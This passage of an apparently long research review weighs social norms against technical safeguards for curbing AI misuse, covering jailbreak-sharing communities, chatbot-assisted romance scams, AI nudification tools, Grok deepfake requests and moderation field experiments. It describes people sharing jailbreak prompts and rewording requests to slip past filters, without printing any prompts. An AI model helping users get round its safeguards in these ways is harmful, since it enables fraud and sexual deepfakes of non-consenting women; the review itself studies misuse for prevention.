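Early jailbreakers had motives much like those of people who enjoy puzzles. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in public discussions. Most jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed these systems' weaknesses. Some enjoyed the attention, including one whose post was seen by about 100,000 people, and another hoped to be hired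 to do it professionally.

They were careful to credit each other's ideas, and only one recalled being criticised, once, for publishing jailbreaks. The injunctive norm among these people therefore strongly favoured publication. They had some reason to see it as a public service, since developers used the published examples to find and fix weaknesses.

But the interviewees all said they meant no harm, and they included employees of Microsoft and Google. Someone who wanted a jailbreak to commit fraud had little reason to volunteer. The study is therefore better evidence about who invented the early jailbreaks than about who used them.

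Some sites ranked jailbreak prompts by user votes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one of them, JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the most popular prompts appeared at the top. The votes gave prompt authors recognition and helped strangers choose which prompts to copy.

Developers controlled the chatbots, so they could update them to resist jailbreaks. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time, though revised versions of the best ones could still succeed. Updates like this probably frustrate casual users whose copied prompts stop working. They also give the group that shares jailbreaks a reason to continue, because its members need new prompts.

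All of this describes a much smaller scene than today's. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were really active. By late 2025 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 200,000 followers, about 15 times as many as in Shen and colleagues' study. The subreddit had also begun to overlap with deepfake forums. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that one user of the subreddit asked for a sexual deepfake and another supplied it. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED asked about them.

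Reddit then banned the whole forum in December 2025, and users complained that they had no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited a rule against interfering with the site, so the ban probably did little to persuade anyone that jailbreaking chatbots is wrong. X planned to forbid jailbreaking explicitly in its terms of service from 15 January 2026.

Followers who wanted to continue could go elsewhere. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. The platforms served different roles, and some people were making money. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures report, says jailbreaking was once "a niche community interest". Jailbreaking has probably shifted from play towards profit, but the contrast with the 2023 interviews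 exaggerates the shift because Inie and colleagues recruited public enthusiasts, while Open Measures was studying cybercrime.

### Fraud needs no applause

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks, then persuade the person to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Managers then took over to extract the money.

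The workers followed scripts and had to meet quotas under threat of violence. Their bosses also overcharged them to keep them in debt, and one worker recalled a bill for "breathing seaside air". Persuading these workers that fraud is wrong would be pointless, since many presumably believed that already. The syndicates wanted money and forced them to work whether or not they approved.

Scammers already use chatbots widely, for translation among other things, and may be able to automate much more. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The study was small and neither partner asked for the volunteers' savings, but the result is worrying. Trafficked workers in scam operations can sometimes escape and talk to researchers or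 the police. If syndicates replace these workers with software, there will be fewer potential witnesses.

Technical safeguards did no better than community norms against this kind of fraud. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them, because the messages were friendly and looked harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about phishing emails. Banks, messaging platforms and the police are probably better placed to intervene than the scammers' peers or the model.

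Criminal communities still matter to people who take up cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read several thousand of them. New members valued the friendships and identity that came with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself. A chatbot that explains hacking therefore replaces only part of what a forum offers. Beginners also got more use out of ready-made scripts from other members than out of AI coding tools.

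The forums' culture shaped who joined and how they learned, but money seems to better explain what members used AI for. Adoption was strongest in schemes that were already largely automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that chatbots' safeguards were limiting new forms of harm. Most of this evidence predates the much more capable models of 2026, so it may understate what criminals can do with AI now.

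The market for unrestricted chatbots is further evidence that safeguards get in criminals' way. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service that can write malicious software, sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. But the sellers' advertising doesn't prove that the service works well. Hughes and colleagues saw many people ask for free access to earlier services of this kind, but very few discuss whether those services had been useful.

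Professional operations can also create the false appearance of a norm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a propaganda network of Russian origin, that sometimes generated batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram then posted the comments as if they came from different parts of the world. Someone who reads such comments to find out what other people think may mistake them for the views of real, unconnected people.

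### One determined person

Norms against mass murder are probably one reason so few people attempt it, but they are already about as strong as norms get, and anyone who still wants to do it has rejected them. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has prevented more mass-casualty attacks than a lack of motivation. If so, AI that supplies the missing expertise removes the main protection, and the model's safeguards have to replace it.

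It is tempting to conclude that rare, catastrophic harms favour safeguards as a matter of arithmetic. They don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people try to build a biological weapon and each independently has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If a change in norms halves the number of people who try, the chance falls to 65%. If a safeguard halves each person's chance of success, it falls to 64%. Both results are nearly the same, and either would be terrible. The case for safeguards depends on which number we can change. A developer may be able to reduce a novice's chance of success from 10% to 1%, which would lower the overall risk to 18%. It is hard to imagine a campaign that would persuade 18 of the 20 people to give up.

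Norms can influence such attacks. A small extremist group may admire killers even though everybody outside it is horrified, and a friend who hears about a plan may or may not think it right to call the police. But we can learn very little about this risk from national surveys of attitudes or the average opinion of a chatbot's users.

Cyberattacks are more varied. Much everyday cybercrime depends on forums where beginners find tools and meet others, so norms have some influence there, but state-backed spies answer to their employers. Hughes and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic says cyber-espionage groups used its coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale, though a rebuttal suggests these efforts often failed.

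Companies already rely on access control for the most dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

This arrangement partly solves the problem of missing context. A security researcher and a criminal might ask the same question about a software flaw, and the model can't easily tell them apart. Vetting the organisation beforehand gives Anthropic some of the information that the question doesn't contain. Anthropic can do this without changing what criminals think of hacking, but it has to trust the approved organisations. Their employees could misuse the model or let somebody else in, so professional norms still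 matter. The arrangement also doesn't restrict open-weight models from other developers.

### Where norms should matter most

Norms should have the most influence when many participants are casual, an audience can see what they do, and the harm builds up over many small acts. The table gives rough judgements of how well the main kinds of misuse meet these conditions.

| Misuse | Many casual users? | Visible audience? | Does harm build up over many acts? |
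|---|---|---|---|
| Racist image campaigns | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Mocking fakes of dead public figures | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Sexual deepfakes | Often | On forums and X, but not in private apps | Partly, as one image can be enough |
| Jailbreak sharing | Many readers, few authors | Yes | Less so, as one prompt can serve thousands |
| Romance-baiting scams | No | No | Partly, as one scam can ruin a victim |
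| Biological attacks | No | Rarely | No |

Casual participants have no strong reason to take part, so a friend's laughter or disgust may decide whether they do. They can't learn a norm from behaviour they never see, and nobody can praise or shame them for what they do in private. When the harm comes from the number of acts, persuading half the participants to stop removes roughly half of it. Persuading half of the people who write jailbreaks to stop might achieve much less, because readers could copy prompts from the other half.

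These conditions identify the misuse that norms influence most, but they don't show that norms have more influence than safeguards. Casual users are also the people a refusal is most likely to stop. The racist image campaign meets the conditions about as well as any case, yet journalists were reporting on it within two days of Microsoft opening the new generator to everyone. 4chan's users surely held much the same views a month earlier, but they had no free tool that could turn those views into realistic pictures.

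## Can platforms change what their users treat as acceptable?

Platforms can get some users to behave a little better by showing them the rules, asking them to reconsider a post or having somebody object to it. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which users or discussions get a message and compare them with the rest. Nearly all of these experiments dealt with insults, racism and everyday rule-breaking among mixed audiences. None took place in a forum whose members meet to abuse people, so it is much less clear that the same methods would work on a deepfake board.

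### Showing people the rules

In 2016 the Reddit forum r/science had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed roughly half of newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day trial in which software pinned the forum's rules to the top of some discussions, chosen at random from 2,190. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the rules, so they couldn't treat those discussions more leniently.

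Posting the rules made newcomers' comments 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them. It also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70%, despite the common worry that strict rules scare newcomers away.

More comments can also mean more unacceptable ones. Suppose that without posted rules, newcomers would have written 100 comments and moderators would have removed 52, the usual rate. With the rules posted, newcomers would write 170 and moderators would remove 44%, or about 75. The forum would gain 47 acceptable comments and 23 unacceptable ones. That is a good result for a science forum, but it might not be where the unacceptable comments are abusive, because the harm to a target depends on the number of abusive comments rather than their share.

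The effect on participation also varied. In a first analysis of the trial, Matias (2016) found that posting rules reduced newcomers' comments by about 65% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. The trial included only 24 of these sessions, and their rules notice was longer and worded differently.

The notice in ordinary discussions listed the rules, explained the penalties and gave the number of moderators. Newcomers therefore learned both what the forum disapproved of and that they would probably be caught if they did it, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Matias also couldn't tell whether the same people behaved better or different people chose to comment. If the rules mainly kept troublemakers from commenting, some may have made trouble elsewhere.

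A newer Reddit feature, Post Guidance, checks a post against a community's rules as the user writes it. If titles must end with a question mark, for example, a user who leaves it out sees a message and can't submit the post. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested the feature in 33 communities whose moderators had agreed to use it (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). They gave it to a random half of the 97,616 people who began writing a post there in July and August 2023, and followed each person for 28 days.

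People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but a smaller share of their posts were removed (47% compared with 57%). The number that stayed up rose by 5% to 6%. Automatic removals fell by 35%, while removals by human moderators didn't fall. The researchers suspect that some people learned from the messages how to reword a forbidden post so the software would miss it. Among people who submitted something, those with the feature had 18% more removals by moderators. This fits the suspicion, but the feature had discouraged some people from posting, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

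Grok's users may have done something similar when they moved from bikinis to other revealing outfits. A message that explains exactly why a request failed can help honest users comply, but it can also show others how to get round the rule. Post Guidance is also partly a technical safeguard, because users whose posts it blocks have to follow the rule to post at all, whether or not they think anyone cares about it.

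### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial on Twitter with 219,052 users who had written at least one reply that Twitter's software rated as offensive. When people in a random half of the group tried to send such a reply, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway.

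The users who got prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2, and no fewer replies overall. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. Of 100 sampled edits, 37 made the reply less offensive, 3 made it more offensive, and 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

The published figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from replies that people cancelled or cleaned up after a prompt, and the rest from people later drafting fewer offensive replies. The number of people who wrote at least five offensive replies during the trial was 12.9% lower in the prompted group, according to the paper's counts, though its discussion section gives the figure as 20%.

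Even the later reduction may not mean that anyone's standards changed. Twitter used the same software to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies, so users who learned to disguise their insults would appear to be sending fewer. The prompts also became less effective with repetition, as people cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share each time after that.

People who went on to get five or more prompts were as likely to cancel their first prompted reply as people who got only one. So prompts may influence even frequent offenders, at least the first time they see one.

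### Objections from strangers

Besides receiving prompts from the platform, users can object to each other's behaviour. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) tested whether the effect of an objection depends on who makes it. In 2015 he found 242 white men on Twitter who regularly used offensive language and had aimed a racist slur at another user. He sent no reply to about a fifth of them. Each of the others got a reply from an account he controlled, saying that such language hurts real people. The accounts showed a cartoon of a white or black man and had either at most ten followers or more than 500, most of them bought by Munger.

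Only rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur. Men who received these rebukes used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week than the men Munger left alone, and 0.11 fewer times a day over the first month. After two months there was no significant difference. Rebukes from the other three kinds of account also seemed to reduce its use, but by less. Each group had only about 50 men, so it is uncertain how much the messenger matters.

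A rebuke can also backfire. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those who heard from a black man with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. Munger had expected identifiable men to respond better than anonymous ones, but the opposite happened. He advises caution about the result because the men had chosen how anonymous to be and may have differed in other ways. He later ran an experiment on partisans who were abusive during the 2016 American election campaign, and found that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one (Munger, 2021, *Don't @ Me*).

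In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues varied the content of the reply instead of the sender. They studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2020–21. Some got a reply meant to arouse empathy, such as one saying that this language hurts African Americans. Others got a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet, or a funny animal picture with a caption asking them to stop. A control group got no reply.

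The empathetic reply made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet. Over the next four weeks, they also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets. But they posted about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the share that was xenophobic didn't change significantly, so they may have tweeted less without changing their views. None of these results is individually significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, though a joint test suggests that empathy had some effect. Neither the reminder nor the animal pictures had a consistent effect.

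Many of the same researchers ran a larger trial a year later, with 2,102 users. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.7% of people deleted their tweet after a reply that asked them to consider the target's perspective, compared with 5.1% of those who got no reply. The difference was less than half that in the earlier trial. The xenophobic share of people's later tweets again did not change significantly.

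The trial also included a plain statement of disapproval, the closest any of these replies came to an injunctive norm. Among people who received it, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly more than in the control group. But none of the perspective messages did significantly better than disapproval, so the trial does not show that empathy works better.

Objections may also affect onlookers. Tweets that got a perspective message averaged 0.9 likes over the following four weeks, compared with 2.0 in the control group. If the effect is real, an objection can reduce the approval that rewards the abuser. However, the researchers counted deleted tweets as receiving no likes, and the result is not significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

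Of the 418 replies that the researchers' accounts received, only 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the abuse or attacked the account.

### Calling it harassment

A platform can label an act as harassment so that onlookers recognise it as such. Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment*, interviewed 18 users of HeartMob, a site where people facing harassment can ask volunteers for support. Targets felt the label confirmed that what had happened to them was serious. Volunteers who saw so many incidents labelled as harassment realised the scale of the problem and were motivated to help. The researchers also argue that visible labels teach other users what is unacceptable on a site.

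People who join a site to help victims already care about harassment, so these interviews are weak evidence of how a label would affect an indifferent onlooker. The 2018 experiment with the fictional Amy and Sarah is better evidence, because participants judged the harassment less deserved after reading one objection to it. But the experiment tested criticism from another user, and a label from a company might have more or less authority.

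Labels could be particularly useful for networked harassment. *Online Harassment* (Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu, 2023) found in surveys of American adults that people considered repeated harassment more harmful than a single incident, but saw no difference between harassment by a group and by one person. An onlooker usually sees only a few of the messages a target gets. The platform can see them all, so a label could show people, before they post, how many messages the target has already received.

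### Warnings about illegal searches

Pornhub has run a much larger programme for people in Britain who appear to be searching for sexual images of children. Since early 2021 it has shown them a warning that such images are illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that offers the same help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings shown by the end of August 2023.

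Searches that triggered the warning declined significantly over the period. The evaluation also reports that most sessions with one such search didn't contain another, and NWG Network, a British charity, puts the share at 82%. These results are promising, but the evaluation had no control group and no data from before the warnings began, so we don't know how many people would have stopped after one search anyway. Some may have moved to another site, or returned in a new session and been counted as a different person.

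It is also hard to tell what the chatbot added. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* says that the chatbot "has led to a decrease" in searches, but the foundation helped develop the chatbot, and the warning appeared alongside it for nearly the whole period. Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks in 2023, but it had changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding two months, so the evaluators couldn't isolate the effect of each change.

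Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the support site and at least 68 calls or chats, from 46 people. Offering help may still be worthwhile, since the warnings cost little to show and helping even one of those people could protect a child.

Pornhub's owner also shows deterrence messages when users search for terms that suggest an interest in intimate images shared without consent. It could properly test these messages by withholding them from a random group of users for a few weeks. Withholding a warning about child abuse would be harder to justify, but the company could randomly vary the warning's wording.

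### Which beliefs did the messages address?

None of the field trials asked users, before or after the message, what they thought others did or approved of, so we know which belief each message addressed but not whether that belief changed.

| Message | Study | Belief it mainly addressed | How long researchers measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules above a discussion | Matias | What the forum approves of, and the risk of removal | 29 days |
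| Guidance while writing | Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | What moderators will allow | 28 days |
| Prompt to reconsider | Katsaros and colleagues | At most a hint of disapproval | Six weeks |
| Rebuke from a stranger | Munger | What others approve of, and harm to the target | Two months |
| Appeal to empathy or perspective | Hangartner and colleagues; Gennaro and colleagues | Harm to the target | Four weeks |
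| Reminder about friends and family | Hangartner and colleagues | The risk that people they know will find out | Four weeks |
| Warning about illegal searches | Scanlan and colleagues | What the law forbids, and perhaps the risk of being caught | About two years, without a control group |

No message in the table mainly told people what most others do. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested such a message in an online experiment with 4,081 people, using a simulated social media feed. The experiment compared seven messages that participants saw on entering, including one about what others do and one about what others approve of. None of the seven significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The message about what others do increased engagement, but only with fairly harmless posts.

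That is discouraging, but a single message shown on entry may not be a fair test of norms. People form their expectations of others from everything they see, and one sentence is a small part of a whole feed. This could also explain why the effect of Munger's rebukes faded, as the men presumably went back to reading the same accounts.

Messages about what others do can also advertise the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If a campaign truthfully announced that Pornhub had shown 4.4 million warnings, someone attracted to children might conclude that many others share his interest. The campaign could instead report, from the same evaluation, that more than 99.8% of British sessions contained no search that triggered a warning, which presents the behaviour as rare.

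The same choice arises with sexual deepfakes. Adults could be told that 99% of people surveyed in ten countries did not report making a deepfake pornographic video, which is more useful than being told that deepfakes are everywhere. A deepfake forum can't do this with its own numbers, because its members do make or request such images. An accurate descriptive message there would have to describe people outside the forum, whose opinion the members may not care about.

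### Would this work in a deepfake forum?

The trials by Munger, Hangartner and Gennaro come closest to testing a hostile audience, since every participant had posted racist abuse. But the participants were on Twitter, where many users disapproved of racism and the company sometimes suspended offenders. On 4chan's deepfake threads, a newcomer who reads one objection will also read many posts praising the images.

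Rules and writing guidance depend on moderators who support them. The moderators of MrDeepFakes, a deepfake forum, used their authority to keep out poor-quality work and, less consistently, deepfakes of private individuals. A feature such as Post Guidance would have helped them run the forum more effectively, but outsiders can't use it to impose a norm that the moderators reject.

Members can reply without a moderator's permission, but the replies need to come from someone credible. Munger's results suggest that means someone the members look up to and regard as one of their own. On 4chan that person is probably an admired provider, since providers like this already set conditions that requesters obey. A provider who publicly refused to make fakes of private women might influence more people than many outsiders would. Some skilled makers turn down such work, but they have little reason to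 spend their time arguing on a forum whose members want it.

Appeals to empathy may work on someone who hasn't thought about the woman in an image, but some 4chan users want to distress her and would be pleased to read a moving description of her suffering. She is also the person most likely to be harmed by a backlash, because an angry poster on a deepfake forum can make another image of her instead of just insulting the objector, as someone might on Twitter. Even a polite objection could show her picture to more people, since a reply on 4chan usually moves a discussion back to the top of the board.

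*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, which analyses more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, offers some hope that objections can help when organised extremists are present. Plainly stated opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, and sarcasm could also help, especially when organised extreme groups were taking part. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because people choose which discussions to join and how to speak in them. The extremists were also posting on a public site, where they had to share the audience with their opponents.

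Messages about the risk of being caught may transfer best to these forums, because they work on people who don't share the wider norm. The belief that nobody gets arrested makes the abuse feel safe, and telling forum members about the prosecutions of 2026 would correct it. It might also drive some of them to encrypted apps. The reminder about friends and family had no consistent effect on Twitter, but embarrassment is a much milder threat than prison.

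These methods should work better where most of the audience hasn't accepted the abuse, as on X. Most people with a confirmed sexual request to Grok in early 2026 appeared only once, and a prompt or an objection might have deterred some of them. But the gain could be small. If prompts had prevented the same 6.4% as in Twitter's trial, there would have been about 98 fewer confirmed cases, whereas suspending people after a first case could have prevented 687. A platform can do both, and prompts reach people before they hurt anyone.

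Better trials would change what a whole group sees instead of sending one message to one person. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes one possible design. Researchers created six Reddit forums for political discussion, randomly assigned people to them and emphasised civility in two. Nobody should create deepfake forums for research, but schools could adapt the design. They could ask pupils anonymously what they think of fake nudes, tell a random half of the year groups how their own classmates answered, and compare reports of abuse between the two halves over the following year. If most pupils privately disapprove, those told the results would learn this before a few of them form a group that accepts fake nudes.

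## Can AI developers shape how people use their tools?

Developers influence norms even when they think they are only setting a filter. When a chatbot refuses to undress a woman in a photograph, the user doesn't get the image and also learns that the company considers the request wrong. If the chatbot complies, that suggests to the user that such requests are fine.

A company's refusals can make the effects of norms and safeguards hard to tell apart. If people ask for fewer fake nudes after a company starts refusing to make them, some may have learned that asking is pointless, while others may have come to think it is wrong, and either change would reduce requests.

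An experiment could separate the effect of a tool's stated reason for refusing from the effect of the block itself. Researchers could show people how a tool responds when somebody else asks for a humiliating picture of an invented person. One group would see the tool produce the picture, another would see a neutral notice that the image is unavailable, and a third would see a refusal on the grounds that the person hadn't agreed. Everyone would then use a different tool that blocks nothing, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what they had just watched. Watching someone else's request helps because people whose own request has failed may ask again simply because they still want the picture.

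Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of those who saw the picture later requested a similar one, compared with 27% of those who saw the neutral notice and 18% of those who saw the refusal. The failure to produce a picture would then account for 3 points of the 12-point difference, and the stated objection for the other 9. A company could run a simpler version of this experiment with real users by randomly varying the notice they see when it blocks a request, without giving anyone an image it would otherwise have withheld.

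Without such an experiment, counts of requests are more informative than counts of images. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. More than half came in roughly the two weeks to 11 January, an average of over 15,000 a day. The rate fell to about 1,200 a day in February and about 500 in March.

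People largely stopped asking for sexualised images, so a filter alone doesn't explain the fall in their number. We can't tell why people stopped, because X's restrictions coincided with Musk's threats and perhaps with the end of a fad. ISD's search may also have missed requests that used new wording.

### What users see of each other

Developers choose whether a tool's output is public. On X, ISD found requests in threads beneath women's own pictures, often growing more vulgar as the thread went on, and it identified public humiliation as a common motive. Keeping output private removes the audience for that humiliation and the examples that newcomers copy. A user can still post the picture, but that takes another step.

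Private tools, whose users mostly can't see each other, can be very popular, though. ISD identified 181 websites that sexualise uploaded photographs, with about 40 million unique visitors a month combined. That total may count people more than once if they visited several sites, and many visitors may never make an image, but it still shows a lot of interest in these tools.

Users of nudification sites can't observe how common the practice is, so marketing can shape their impression of it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that one site claimed more than 100,000 daily users. True or not, the number makes undressing people with AI look ordinary. The sites also pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers, so what looks like a friend's recommendation may be a paid advertisement.

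*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski et al., 2025) examined 20 nudify sites page by page. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and 17 showed women in varying states of undress on the first page. Ten said that users needed the consent of the person in the picture, three of them only in their terms of service, and none checked whether users had it. The sites therefore make the practice look normal to visitors, with at most a sentence about consent to suggest otherwise.

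Advertising seems to bring in few visits directly. On the ten busiest sites in ISD's study, display adverts accounted for 2.7% of visits and social media for 3.6%, while more than half of visits were direct. But someone who finds a site through an advert and then returns directly ten times counts as one advert visit and ten direct visits, so adverts may bring in a larger share of users than of visits. Neither ISD nor Gibson's team tested whether the marketing changed anyone's idea of what is acceptable.

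Companies that carry adverts for nudify tools, or offer the apps in their stores, may also make them look respectable. ISD found more than 600 identical adverts for such tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both platforms, has promised to act against such promotion. Apple and Google have made more visible progress. In March 2026, common search terms readily turned up nudify apps in their stores, but by June the same searches no longer did.

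### Leaderboards and bounties

The model-sharing site Civitai rewarded its users in several ways. They could give each other Buzz, a virtual currency, and vote for models to be featured in online image generators. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) also describes a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which covered models of YouTubers and Instagram users as well as famous people.

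Wagner and Cetinic analysed more than 40 million images from Civitai and found that the share rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The category appears to include everything above the mildest rating, so some of these images show only revealing clothes or light violence. They argue that the site's rewards and the community's habits reinforced each other. This is plausible, but they did not compare Civitai with a similar site that had no rewards. Commercial image generators were refusing sexual requests, so people who wanted such images might have gathered on Civitai anyway. The release of SDXL, which was apparently trained on adult images, may also have contributed.

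Civitai's bounties were a more direct incentive. A user described what they wanted and offered Buzz, and others competed to make it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly half were for adult content, and that share grew over time. Adult bounties paid $6.00 on average, compared with $5.30 for the rest, so higher prices probably don't explain much of the growth, though some requesters paid extra outside the system.

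Of all the bounties, 323 were for the likeness of a real person, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 were classed as unsuitable for work, but someone who downloads an add-on made for an innocent request can use it to make sexual content.

The bounties can't have led directly to many of the site's deepfake models. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 add-ons that imitated real people. If each of the 323 bounties had produced one add-on, they would account for about 1% of that total. Any larger effect would have to come from other users seeing the bounties and concluding that paying for a model of somebody's face was normal on Civitai.

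Civitai tried to communicate a different norm through a notice on some bounties that only work-safe images of the person were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the milder requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 adult ones (58%). In August 2024 the company banned all bounties for real people, yet Ghosh and colleagues found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper.

Some members cared about consent too. When users questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the pictures were of their wife. The site had no way to check this, so the objectors couldn't do much more.

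According to Wagner and Cetinic, when Civitai extended the ban to the whole site in May 2025, it justified the decision mainly as a way to comply with regulations. It offered little moral argument, so a member who thought deepfakes were harmless would have had little reason to change his mind. About 5,000 of the models later appeared on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, though a moral argument might not have prevented this.

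### Asking the person in the picture

OpenAI's video app Sora built permission into the product. People followed a series of instructions to prove who they were and could then let friends use their likeness, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). The app notified them when someone did. At launch, it didn't accept uploaded photographs of people. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* adds that people could withdraw permission at any time. The usual way to put a friend in a video was therefore to get their permission, whereas Grok edited strangers' photographs on X without theirs.

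However, people who let others use their face may not agree to every video made with it. Users at first had almost no control over what others did with their likeness, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. The system also failed to stop users from making videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and OpenAI then promised stronger protections in a joint statement with him and the actors' union, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

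OpenAI later decided to accept photographs of family and friends if the user declared that those people had agreed, according to FutureFive Australia. Seven of the 20 nudify sites that Gibson's team studied also told users, before they made an image, that they needed consent. A company can easily add such a statement, so users have little reason to take it seriously unless the company enforces it. OpenAI said it would moderate videos made from these photographs more strictly than those made with its likeness settings.

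It would be useful to know whether Sora's users became more likely to ask permission elsewhere. OpenAI could have compared them with people who used a version without the settings, but it announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app.

### Rules, bans and refusals

When people see others openly violating a company's usage policy, they learn what they can get away with. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, and found that 87.6% broke the site's rules on pornography and deepfakes. The researchers looked specifically for sexual services, so this isn't the rate for Fiverr as a whole. Still, a customer who sees hundreds of such listings could reasonably conclude that the rules aren't enforced.

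Closing an account stops its user, at least until they open another. It may also deter others, but only if they hear about it. The earlier estimate for suspending Grok users leaves out this deterrence. X could publish the number of accounts it closes for making sexual deepfakes, without naming anyone.

The wording of a refusal probably matters too. When Grok declined to remove a woman's dress and offered a "less explicit version" instead, its reply implied that the user had asked for slightly too much. Mentioning the woman's consent would instead make clear that her permission matters. But a company has to be careful about accusing users, since some will be editing pictures of themselves. A refusal such as "This tool doesn't undress people in photographs" states a norm without assuming bad intent.

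Most of the evidence on developers' choices is observational. The randomised trials in the table tested messages on social platforms, and people may react differently to an AI tool they use alone.

| Choice | Main example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public or private output | Grok on X | Observation, while several other things changed |
| Rankings and bounties | Civitai | Observation, without a comparison site |
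| Advertising | Nudify sites | Observation of the marketing, not its effects |
| Consent settings | Sora | News reports and the company's own account |
| Usage policies | Fiverr and Civitai | Observation of violations |
| Account bans | Grok users on X | A calculation from observed cases |
| Wording of refusals | Prompts on Twitter, guidance on Reddit | Randomised trials of similar messages |

### What tool builders expect of each other

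Developers' own norms affect which of these choices they consider. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from an open source project that makes face-swapping software. Anyone can read, change and reuse the project's code. Its licence allows any use, and its leaders believed they had very little control over what people did with the software.

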